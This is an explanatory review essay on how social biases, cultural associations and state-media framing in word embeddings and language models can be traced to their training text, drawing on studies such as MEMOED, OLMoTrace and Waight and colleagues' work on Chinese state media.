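A correlation between an embedding and a survey doesn't show which texts produced an association, or whether changing those texts would change it. To find out, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) changed the corpus in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They defined an article's contribution to a bias as the effect size with the article in the corpus minus the effect size without it. Retraining without each article in turn would have taken far too long, so they approximated the result by subtracting the article's word counts from the total and estimating how the vectors would shift.

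Their main corpus was twenty years of the *New York Times*, in which science words were associated more with men and arts words more with women (d = 1.14). They used the approximation to pick out the most influential articles, then removed groups of them and retrained the embedding from scratch. The predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association, less than 1% of the corpus, also cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, a different kind of embedding that was not used to choose the articles.

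This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the text and kept the training method the same. They also removed randomly chosen articles as a control. Across this corpus and one made from Simple English Wikipedia, 38 of 40 targeted removals made a significant difference to the effect size, compared with 2 of 36 random removals.

Most of the influential articles had effects that made sense. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association between men and science, as did a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it by putting female words next to scientific ones. Some influential articles contained only synonyms for the test's science and arts words, so a search for pairings of the test's own words would have missed them.

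But the other 99% of the newspaper may still have contained the stereotype. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector depends on few passages, so deleting some of them can change it a lot, and the average along with it. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They had found the texts that most affected the score, which aren't necessarily the texts that would teach a reader to think of science as male.

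### Corpora from one period or place

Researchers can also train separate embeddings on text from different times or communities and compare them. Kozlowski and colleagues describe work by Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), who traced "gay" through the twentieth century as it moved from near "cheerful" and "frolicsome" to near "lesbian" and "bisexual". The word moved because writers used it differently, not because the training method changed.

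Kozlowski and colleagues trained ten embeddings on American books, one for each decade from 1900 to 1999, and others on American and British books from 1890 to 1910. They found that the relationship between gender and class changed slowly but persistently over the century, and that what marked a person's class or gender differed subtly between the two countries. A single embedding trained on all these books would have averaged out these differences.

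The mix of books also changes over time. If libraries hold more technical reports from the 1970s than from the 1910s, a word's position could change without any change in the culture. Kozlowski and colleagues reply that a word's position depends on how people write about it, not how often, and that they found similar associations in news, books, Wikipedia and web pages. This defence is fair for gender but weak for race, given the gap between 0.17 for books and 0.70 for news, though they suggest that converting the book text to lower case may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

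Brunet and colleagues compared word embeddings trained on two corpora. In the *New York Times* embedding, musical instruments were much closer than weapons to pleasant words (d = 1.32). In the Simple English Wikipedia embedding, the difference was negligible (d = 0.11). The Wikipedia embedding also used much shorter vectors, which may explain part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't establish that encyclopaedia writers are neutral about weapons.

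### Chatbots that reject stereotypes

Most companies don't let outsiders see their chatbots' vectors, and they train the chatbots to avoid offensive statements. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the associations remain after this training. GPT-4 did very well on existing tests of bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between people from different groups, it said so 98% of the time.

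They then gave models a list of words and told them to write one of two names or labels after each. In one case GPT-4 had to label seven arts subjects and seven sciences with "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" to five of the arts and two of the sciences, and "boy" to the rest. The score adds the share of "girl" labels that went to arts to the share of "boy" labels that went to sciences, then subtracts 1:

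5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means the model's associations fully match the stereotype, 0 means they are balanced, and −1 means they fully reverse it. Between March and May 2024, Bai and colleagues ran 21 of these tests on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, and found bias on 19 of them. Larger models tended to score higher.

The instructions force a model to choose between two labels, though, so it may be giving the conventional answer to a puzzle. Some labels also have meanings unrelated to race. GPT-4 attached "black" to all eight unpleasant words in one list and "white" to all eight pleasant ones, but English speakers talk of black moods and black days. The models showed less bias when the test used African American names instead.

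Bai and colleagues therefore also looked at decisions. They had GPT-4 invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommend which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to recommend Julia for the weddings workshop. The bias was smaller when they asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 then approved of women studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time.

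Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its own stereotyped list was already in the context when it decided. The researchers also concede that the decision task closely resembled the association test. The result shows that the associations can affect a choice between two people, but not how often they do so when someone asks an ordinary question.

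### Newer models

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated fifteen of the tests with and without this step. The average scores were:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
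| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reduction for Claude is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning.

Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" usually appears with things like damage and illness, though the word itself sounds neutral, while "restore" appears with peace and health. Models associated "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this. Associations that come from the words a word usually appears with seem to persist when models reason. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers taught the models about race, gender and similar topics. If so, reasoning might not reduce a cultural association that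 no developer thought to discourage, such as the idea that certain cultures' breakfasts are exotic.

The gap between models' direct answers and their word associations also appears in Spanish. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most of the association tests they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" in both languages.

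Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues tested several language models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language, in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026). Straattaal mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan, spoken in Suriname; "doekoe", for example, means money. The models associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, as Dutch participants did, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. Here the models gave much the same answer when asked directly. That may be because the association is partly accurate, since Straattaal did develop among young people in cities with many migrants. The association becomes harmful when software uses it to judge someone. Oldenhof and colleagues cite Bui and colleagues (2025), who found that models associated German dialect speakers with being uneducated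 or careless, and that such associations affected simulated hiring decisions.

These tests can't establish where a chatbot's associations came from, because nobody retrained the models without part of their training text. Later training may contribute. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training may have amplified the bias they found in choices between two candidates, because it relies on comparisons. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also develop new social biases as they explore, and these need not have been in the corpus.

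## Tracing an answer back to training documents

Searching a training corpus takes much less computation than retraining a model without some of its documents. If the developer has released the corpus, anyone can search it for documents that might explain an answer. The most thorough work of this kind is about food and clothing, partly because dishes and garments have names that a computer can search for.

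### How MEMOED works

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a method called MEMOED ("memorization from pretraining document") in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They applied it to OLMo-7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, and its training corpus, Dolma.

First, Li and colleagues gave the model unfinished text to continue, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For clothing, the second sentence ended with "is probably wearing". They collected 300 continuations per topic for each of 110 cultures, using "he", "she" and "my neighbor" equally often in the prompts. Another model, Llama 3 70B, then picked out the dishes and garments, which they call symbols. There were 2,370 different food symbols and 1,002 different clothing symbols.

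Next they searched Dolma for documents that contain both a symbol and the name of a culture. Such a document may be poor evidence of a link, since a guide to the world's restaurants could mention biryani, India and sixty other countries. They therefore calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each document:

d_SNR = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A recipe page that mentions India eight times and other countries four times has a ratio of log₂(8/4), or 1. A travel article that mentions India four times and other countries six times has a ratio of about −0.6, and the restaurant guide's ratio is far below −1.

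If the ratio is 0 or higher, the document counts as long as the symbol and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text OLMo-7B could process at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, they have to appear within two sentences of each other. If it is below −1, the document doesn't count. The recipe page would almost certainly count towards the link between biryani and India, the travel article would count only if the two words were within two sentences of each other, and the guide would not count.

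The contribution score is the share of a symbol's documents that count towards a given culture:

contribution score = documents that count towards the culture / all documents containing the symbol

The last step compares this contribution score across all the cultures for which the model produced the symbol. A culture's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. If the z-score is at least 2.6, Li and colleagues class the symbol as memorised for that culture. When the model produced a symbol for five cultures or fewer, they instead class it as memorised for the culture with the highest score, provided that score is above 1/110.

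### Biryani and roast turkey

Li and colleagues class biryani as memorised for India, but they don't class roast turkey as memorised. To illustrate the difference with invented scores, suppose the model produced each dish for ten cultures.

| | Biryani | Roast turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.40 (India) | 0.06 (United States) |
| Second-highest score | 0.08 (Pakistan) | 0.05 (Britain) |
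| Other eight scores | 0.01 each | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Average | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| Standard deviation | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| z-score of the top culture | 2.9 | 2.0 |

India stands out from the other cultures for biryani, while no culture stands out enough for roast turkey.

This approach is weak because it tries to trace each symbol to a single culture. Biryani is a staple in Pakistan too, but because India dominates the documents, MEMOED treats "biryani" in an answer about a Pakistani neighbour as borrowed from India. It also assigns the hijab to Iran, and so treats it as borrowed in answers about Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. In addition, a symbol that the model produced for exactly six or seven cultures can't pass the z-score threshold, even if every document links it to the same culture. This is because the largest possible z-score among n values is √(n − 1), which is about 2.4 for seven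 values.

### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues classed 46% of the food symbols and 26% of the clothing symbols as memorised. These percentages count each symbol once, however often the model wrote it. Memorised symbols made up a far smaller share of the model's actual responses:

| Kind of association | Example | Food responses | Clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | miso soup for Japan | 4% | 1% |
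| Diffuse | chicken, rice, jeans | 79% | 91% |
| Cross-culture | kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak | "gown" for Vietnam | 5% | 3% |

Cultures mentioned in more documents had more memorised symbols (the correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). Nearly all the cultures had at least one memorised food, but only 45 of the 110 had a memorised garment. In answers about food, the memorised share ranged from 42% for Mexico to zero for Trinidad. The amount of text can't fully explain these differences, because India and China both appear often in the corpus, yet the share was almost 30% for India and only 11.5% for China.

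To check the classification, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which symbols were emblematic of their culture. The answers agreed with MEMOED fairly well, especially for clothing. The exceptions included "business suit" and "western style bridal gown", which MEMOED classed as memorised for Japan and India respectively. Li and colleagues think people in those countries use these things a lot without seeing them as emblems. That may be right, but the documents only show that people write about Western bridal gowns in connection with India, not how many Indian brides wear them.

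Diffuse symbols are those that the model produced for at least half of the cultures. There were only about a hundred for each topic, but the model repeated them often. Almost every diffuse clothing symbol was at least a thousand times as frequent in the corpus as the memorised ones, and the model gave more frequent symbols to more cultures (the correlation was 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food). Answers like "a shirt" are seldom wrong, but they give no information about the neighbour. Diffuse symbols also made up about 96% of the clothing answers about Americans. Jeans began as American workwear, so when the model answers "jeans" for a Bolivian, MEMOED can't show whether the answer is based on what everyone wears or on what Americans wear.

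Cross-culture symbols are ones the model memorised for one culture but also uses in answers about another. Most come from well-documented cultures and appear in answers about less documented ones. A culture's symbols appeared more often in answers about other cultures when more documents about food or clothing mentioned that culture (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Li and colleagues suspected that the model links two cultures that appear together in documents on a common theme, and examined four symbols to check whether this was plausible. Documents that mention kimonos, Japan and South Korea tend to be about fashion, art and weddings, while those that mention kimonos, Japan and El Salvador are often about martial arts.

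Weak associations are vaguer descriptions, such as "long top" where the model might have written "salwar". To find them, Li and colleagues asked a version of the model to define its memorised symbols, then looked for answers that matched the definitions. They found no clear relation between weak associations and frequency. Words like "gown" and "robe" fit so many garments that it is hard to be confident the model derived them from any particular one.

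### Arabic words with several meanings

In these results, more text about a culture generally goes with more specific answers. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models can do worse on very frequent words. They built CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things from Arab and Western cultures, in both Arabic and English. In one test, a model had to pick out the name from a short passage. The passages stayed the same while the names changed, so "makloube", an Arab dish, might take the place of "lasagna". Some of the accuracy figures for Llama 3.3 70B were:

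| | Arab names, in Arabic (%) | Western names, in Arabic (%) | Arab names, in English (%) | Western names, in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

In Arabic, the model failed to recognise about a fifth of Arab places as places, but in English it missed hardly any, so the problem had something to do with Arabic.

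The developers of these models keep their training data secret, so Naous and Xu counted how often the names appeared in mC4, a multilingual collection of web text. Models generally did best on names that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They often did badly on names that appeared fewer than ten times, as one would expect, but also on names that appeared more than a million times. The drop for these very common names was much steeper in Arabic.

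Many of the most frequent Arab names are also ordinary words. "Makloube," for example, is the name of a dish and also means "flipped." English distinguishes "Mark" from "mark" with a capital letter, but Arabic has no capitals. Western names usually have no second meaning when written in Arabic letters. Among the most frequent Arab places, the largest models barely reached 70% on names that are also ordinary words, while most models came close to 90% on the other names. Accuracy was highest for places in the Comoros, whose names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic.

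Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use the Arabic script, and the same letters can spell a different word in each. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and dishes whose names appeared more often in text in these languages. The effect was smaller for first names, perhaps because speakers of the other languages use many of the same ones.

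Tokenisation can make both problems worse. The software that divides text into tokens gives frequent strings of letters their own tokens, so a very common word becomes a single token. The model then receives the same token for the town as for the ordinary word and has only context to tell them apart. A rarer name is split into several tokens, and the combination is more distinctive. Models did worst on names made of one token, particularly those with a second meaning. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which contain more whole words, did worse than models with medium-sized ones, but this comparison is less secure because the models also differed in size and training text.

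A model can therefore favour Western names even if its corpus contains plenty of text about Arab life. This matters to developers because adding more Arabic text might not help the model recognise names that already appear too often as ordinary words.

### Nine Asian languages

In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

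One test used sentences that only a local answer fits, such as "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ____." The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to Asian and Western names for the blank. In most languages, the models gave the Western name the higher probability in 30% to 40% of the comparisons. The figure was only slightly higher for sentences that would fit any culture, so the local context had surprisingly little effect. Some of these failures may come from the choice of names, however. The test pairs names at random, so a famous Western dish could get a higher probability than an obscure Korean one even if the model took the context into account.

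In Camellia, unlike in the Arabic study, models were usually better at picking out Asian names than Western ones. In Japanese, for example, Qwen found 88% of the Japanese names and 70% of the Western ones. Llama and Qwen were better at finding Western names in Vietnamese and Urdu. Gemma, however, found 82% of Pakistani names in Urdu and only 61% of Western ones, so Urdu's use of the Arabic script alone doesn't explain the reversal. On the fill-in-the-blank test, switching to English mostly reduced the preference for Western names in the Arabic study, but in Camellia the preference was generally stronger in English, at 40% to 70%.

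Naous and colleagues had no access to the training corpora, so they used the models' vocabularies as a clue to what the corpora contained. A script that was common in the training text should have more tokens. Qwen did better than Llama in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, for which it has more tokens, while Llama did better in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese, which its vocabulary covers better. This supports the idea that the amount of text matters, although other differences between the two models could also explain the results.

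### Searching trillions of tokens

Newer tools can search corpora far too large for researchers to check by hand. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that matches the answers of OLMo 2 32B against all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a more compact index that could extend such searches to petabytes of text (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

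Exact matching fails when the model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on very short passages, but in longer ones the new names broke up the matching text, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first. A paraphrased paragraph about Korean weddings would probably cause the same problem.

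Influence functions use the model's parameters, rather than shared wording, to estimate how a prediction would change if a given document had been missing from training. Brunet and colleagues used a similar method for embeddings, but large language models fit its mathematical assumptions less well. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the method by training small models with and without the sentences that express a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then testing whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. The documents the method picked out were relevant on average but often didn't contain the fact or pattern itself.

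The method has similar problems in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that, for a model with 8 billion parameters, an ordinary keyword search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact. This may be partly because a document can affect a prediction without stating the fact.

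### From a match to a cause

Like OLMoTrace, MEMOED can't prove that a document caused an answer. It shows that the corpus and the model both link biryani with India, but the model might have given the same answer without those documents.

Experiments on facts suggest that documents containing both words are only part of the cause. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers removed passages in which two related names appeared together and continued training. The models learned the facts less well, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every mention of the names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian, where a model still recalled many facts after training on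 text in which no sentence contained both halves of the fact.

MEMOED requires a document to name the culture, so it may leave out some of the most important documents. A cook in Hyderabad who posts a biryani recipe for her neighbours has no reason to write "India" or "Indian", while someone explaining the dish to foreigners almost certainly will. The method therefore gives most weight to writing for outsiders, and it could miss much of what the model learned from the people who eat the dish.

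Frequency is also an imperfect guide to what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model with about a billion parameters was more accurate when documents named both things explicitly. It also reports that what a model learns may depend on when a fact appears in training.

It is also uncertain how far the MEMOED results apply to current chatbots. Li and colleagues studied a 2024 base model with 7 billion parameters and repeated only two of their correlations on a slightly newer version. The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot could change which dishes it mentions. A stronger test of causation would be to train a model further on chosen documents and check whether its answers change.

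Values are harder to trace than dishes because there is often no word to search for. A chatbot that tells a man to set boundaries with his brother may be drawing on thousands of advice columns without repeating a sentence from any of them. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used OLMoTrace on more than 26,000 English answers in which OLMo 2 32B reasoned about moral questions. Only about 3% of the tokens were in passages that matched the training text word for word. Answers that agreed with human judgments overlapped with the training text about as much as those that didn't.

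Farid and colleagues also traced answers in five other languages. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, and for Chinese, Hindi and Russian most came from the corresponding region. Yet when they analysed the moral reasoning, they found that judging actions by their consequences was the dominant approach in five of the six languages. They conclude that models form shared moral abstractions from varied local sources. Low overlap fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a model that closely paraphrased a few documents. The analysis of moral reasoning used a different model, Qwen3.5 27B, whose training text is not public, so nobody has shown that local sources and shared reasoning occur in the same model.

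## State-controlled news in training data: a case traced from text to answer

Political opinions are usually as hard to trace through a corpus as moral advice. Official Chinese news is an exception because the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers finished articles to print, so the same long passages appear on many web pages, where a computer can find them. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this wording from training text to chatbots' answers. They ran six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

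### Official wording in a public corpus

Waight and colleagues compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. One collection contains about 531,000 articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to earlier research, newspapers printed from government scripts. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

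Waight and colleagues compared whole documents using cosine similarity, the same measure used in the tests of word embeddings. A document's vector records how often each sequence of five words occurs in it, so two documents score 0 if they share no such sequence. The researchers counted scores of 0.2 or more as matches, a low threshold, because web pages often surround a copied passage with advertisements and other text. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

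More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the average.

The researchers could identify only about 12% of the matching documents as coming from a government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think that official phrases spread mostly because other people reuse them. If so, a developer who blocked every Chinese state outlet would still train on a lot of those outlets' wording.

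This study shows that the wording is in one public corpus, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on similar text. A match also doesn't prove that the writer supports the government, since critics quote communiqués too.

### Official phrases in commercial models

Because companies keep their corpora secret, Waight and colleagues looked for memorised phrases instead in the second study. They picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn one into the other.

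In January 2025 they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, at least as high a share as of the general phrases.

Slogans are formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. To test this, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in CulturaX. The official phrases were harder to guess than the general ones. Only 6% had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the general phrases, some of which were website disclaimers.

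These companies therefore very probably trained their models on official Chinese text. But a model can complete a phrase without presenting it as true, as with the myth about girls and maths, so memorisation alone doesn't show that the text affected the views in the models' answers.

### Training a model on scripted news

The researchers changed the training text only in the third study. Retraining a large model without official news would have been far too expensive, so they used continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further to predict the next token of extra documents. If copies of the model get different documents but are otherwise treated the same, any consistent difference between their answers comes from the documents.

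The experiment used Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023 and had trained on very little Chinese. One copy was trained further on scripted news. Another was trained on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. A third was trained on Chinese web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media. Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 documents and then had the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had only the fine-tuning.

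After a model was trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o rated its new answers to questions in Chinese as more favourable to China than its earlier ones almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

The copies trained on 64,000 documents gave noticeably different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?", which the researchers asked in Chinese:

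| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds the power. |
| General web text | Yes. It is a unitary state, and the Communist Party leads its government. |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government. |
| Scripted news | No. Its socialist system is a form of democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy". |

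Training on scripted news changed how the model framed the question of whether China is an autocracy, as well as its answer. Without extra training text, the model answers in terms of who holds power. After training on scripted news, it answers in terms of whether the system reflects the people, which it can do without mentioning courts or rival parties. The copy trained on unscripted news also answers that China is not an autocracy, but its reasons are still about how the institutions are arranged, so its answer changed more than its framing.

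Waight and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and another of their examples is less clear-cut. When they asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copies trained on general web text and on unscripted news both answered yes, but the first described a multi-party system and the second added that candidates need government approval. The researchers measured how favourable the answers were, not how they framed the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how often the framing changed.

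The effect was large in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China and in the articles. It was also large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. It was smaller in Korean and smaller still in languages such as Russian and Spanish.

Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, gave the same overall result. But the effect was weaker when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, which suggests that later training can partly offset the corpus. Commercial models get far more of this later training. The researchers also trained Llama on the official text last, and recent training data tends to influence a model more. The experiment shows that official news can tilt a model's answers, but not how much it tilts GPT-4o's.

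### The same question in Chinese and English

If official text affects answers mainly in the language it is written in, commercial models' answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages in November 2023. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt.

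For questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers extended the test to more models in 2024, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

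The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. In nearly half of a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, the user had asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. Any slant in those answers could reach readers who don't know that a chatbot wrote them.

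These two studies show that commercial models answer differently in the two languages, as we would expect from the Llama experiment, but not that state control is the cause. Chinese and English text differ in many other ways, and the language of a prompt also affects answers to ordinary cultural questions.

### Thirty-seven other countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language about the country's politics. In January and February 2025, they asked two GPT models and two Claude models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language.

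In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so a generally positive tone in, say, Turkmen doesn't explain it.

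On its own, this is only a correlation. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and have more text online, and either could affect the answers.

### Why the argument needs all six studies

Waight and colleagues concede that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that the influence of state-controlled media best explains all six results together. Poor translation, for example, might create a gap between Chinese and English answers, but it couldn't explain why Llama 2 became more favourable after training on scripted news. The Llama experiment may not resemble commercial training, but commercial models still show the gap it predicts, which would then need another explanation.

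This is a good argument that state-controlled media has some influence, but a much weaker guide to how much. The least secure step is the inference from Llama to the commercial models, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o without the official text.

Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models current in 2026 and put the results on a companion website. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed many more of the memorised phrases. Across 38 countries, models tended to favour the government more in the national language where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favoured China in both languages, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

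### State media in other languages

Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and used mostly in one country. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026) helps identify those languages. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all from the FineWeb training sets. It covers independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose editorial line the state controls.

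| Language | Pages from state media (%) | Share of those from controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Turkmen | 8.3 | 62.8 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 74.8 |

In Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, almost all the remaining state media pages come from outlets with no label, so the true share of controlled outlets could be higher. The "controlled" label also covers foreign state media, such as Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster whose Uyghur service is highly critical of Beijing, so the Uyghur pages may include opposing governments' accounts of the same events.

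The 0.2% for Chinese is not directly comparable to the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, because the two projects used different corpora and counted different things. WorldStateMedia counts pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. If official wording spreads as widely in Turkmen as in Chinese, the table understates how much of it appears in the Turkmen data.

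In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump began in late 2024, mainly because independent publishers started blocking web crawlers. These figures use the dataset's 2025 labels for every year, although the American government's broadcasters counted as independent until 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

The articles also show how outlets can frame an event with a single verb. In English, Russian-controlled outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The comparison used about 216,000 English articles from the Russian outlets and about 4,000 from the Ukrainian ones. Most English text about Crimea comes from other sources, so a model won't necessarily adopt the Russian verb.

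State media can also affect answers without being in the training data, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. In an experiment on territorial disputes, researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, state media articles to consult. Answers differed most between languages when each question came with English-language articles from the country associated with the question's language. A test of a chatbot that searches the web may therefore detect the influence of current news as well as its training text.

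### Ordinary Chinese text

Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without direction from the state. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, since general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics, so the official scripts add to the effect.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining effect comes from public feeling. Censors remove criticism from the Chinese web before a crawler can collect it, so the state has filtered "general web text" too. A copy of Llama trained on Chinese text from Taiwan or the diaspora would be a useful comparison.

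The audit of 37 countries suggests that patriotism is not a complete explanation. Models don't favour Norway in Norwegian, as they should if people everywhere wrote warmly about their own country. People in unfree countries may still write more favourably about theirs, out of fear or conviction, but whether a model should reproduce what they write is a separate question.

### DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan

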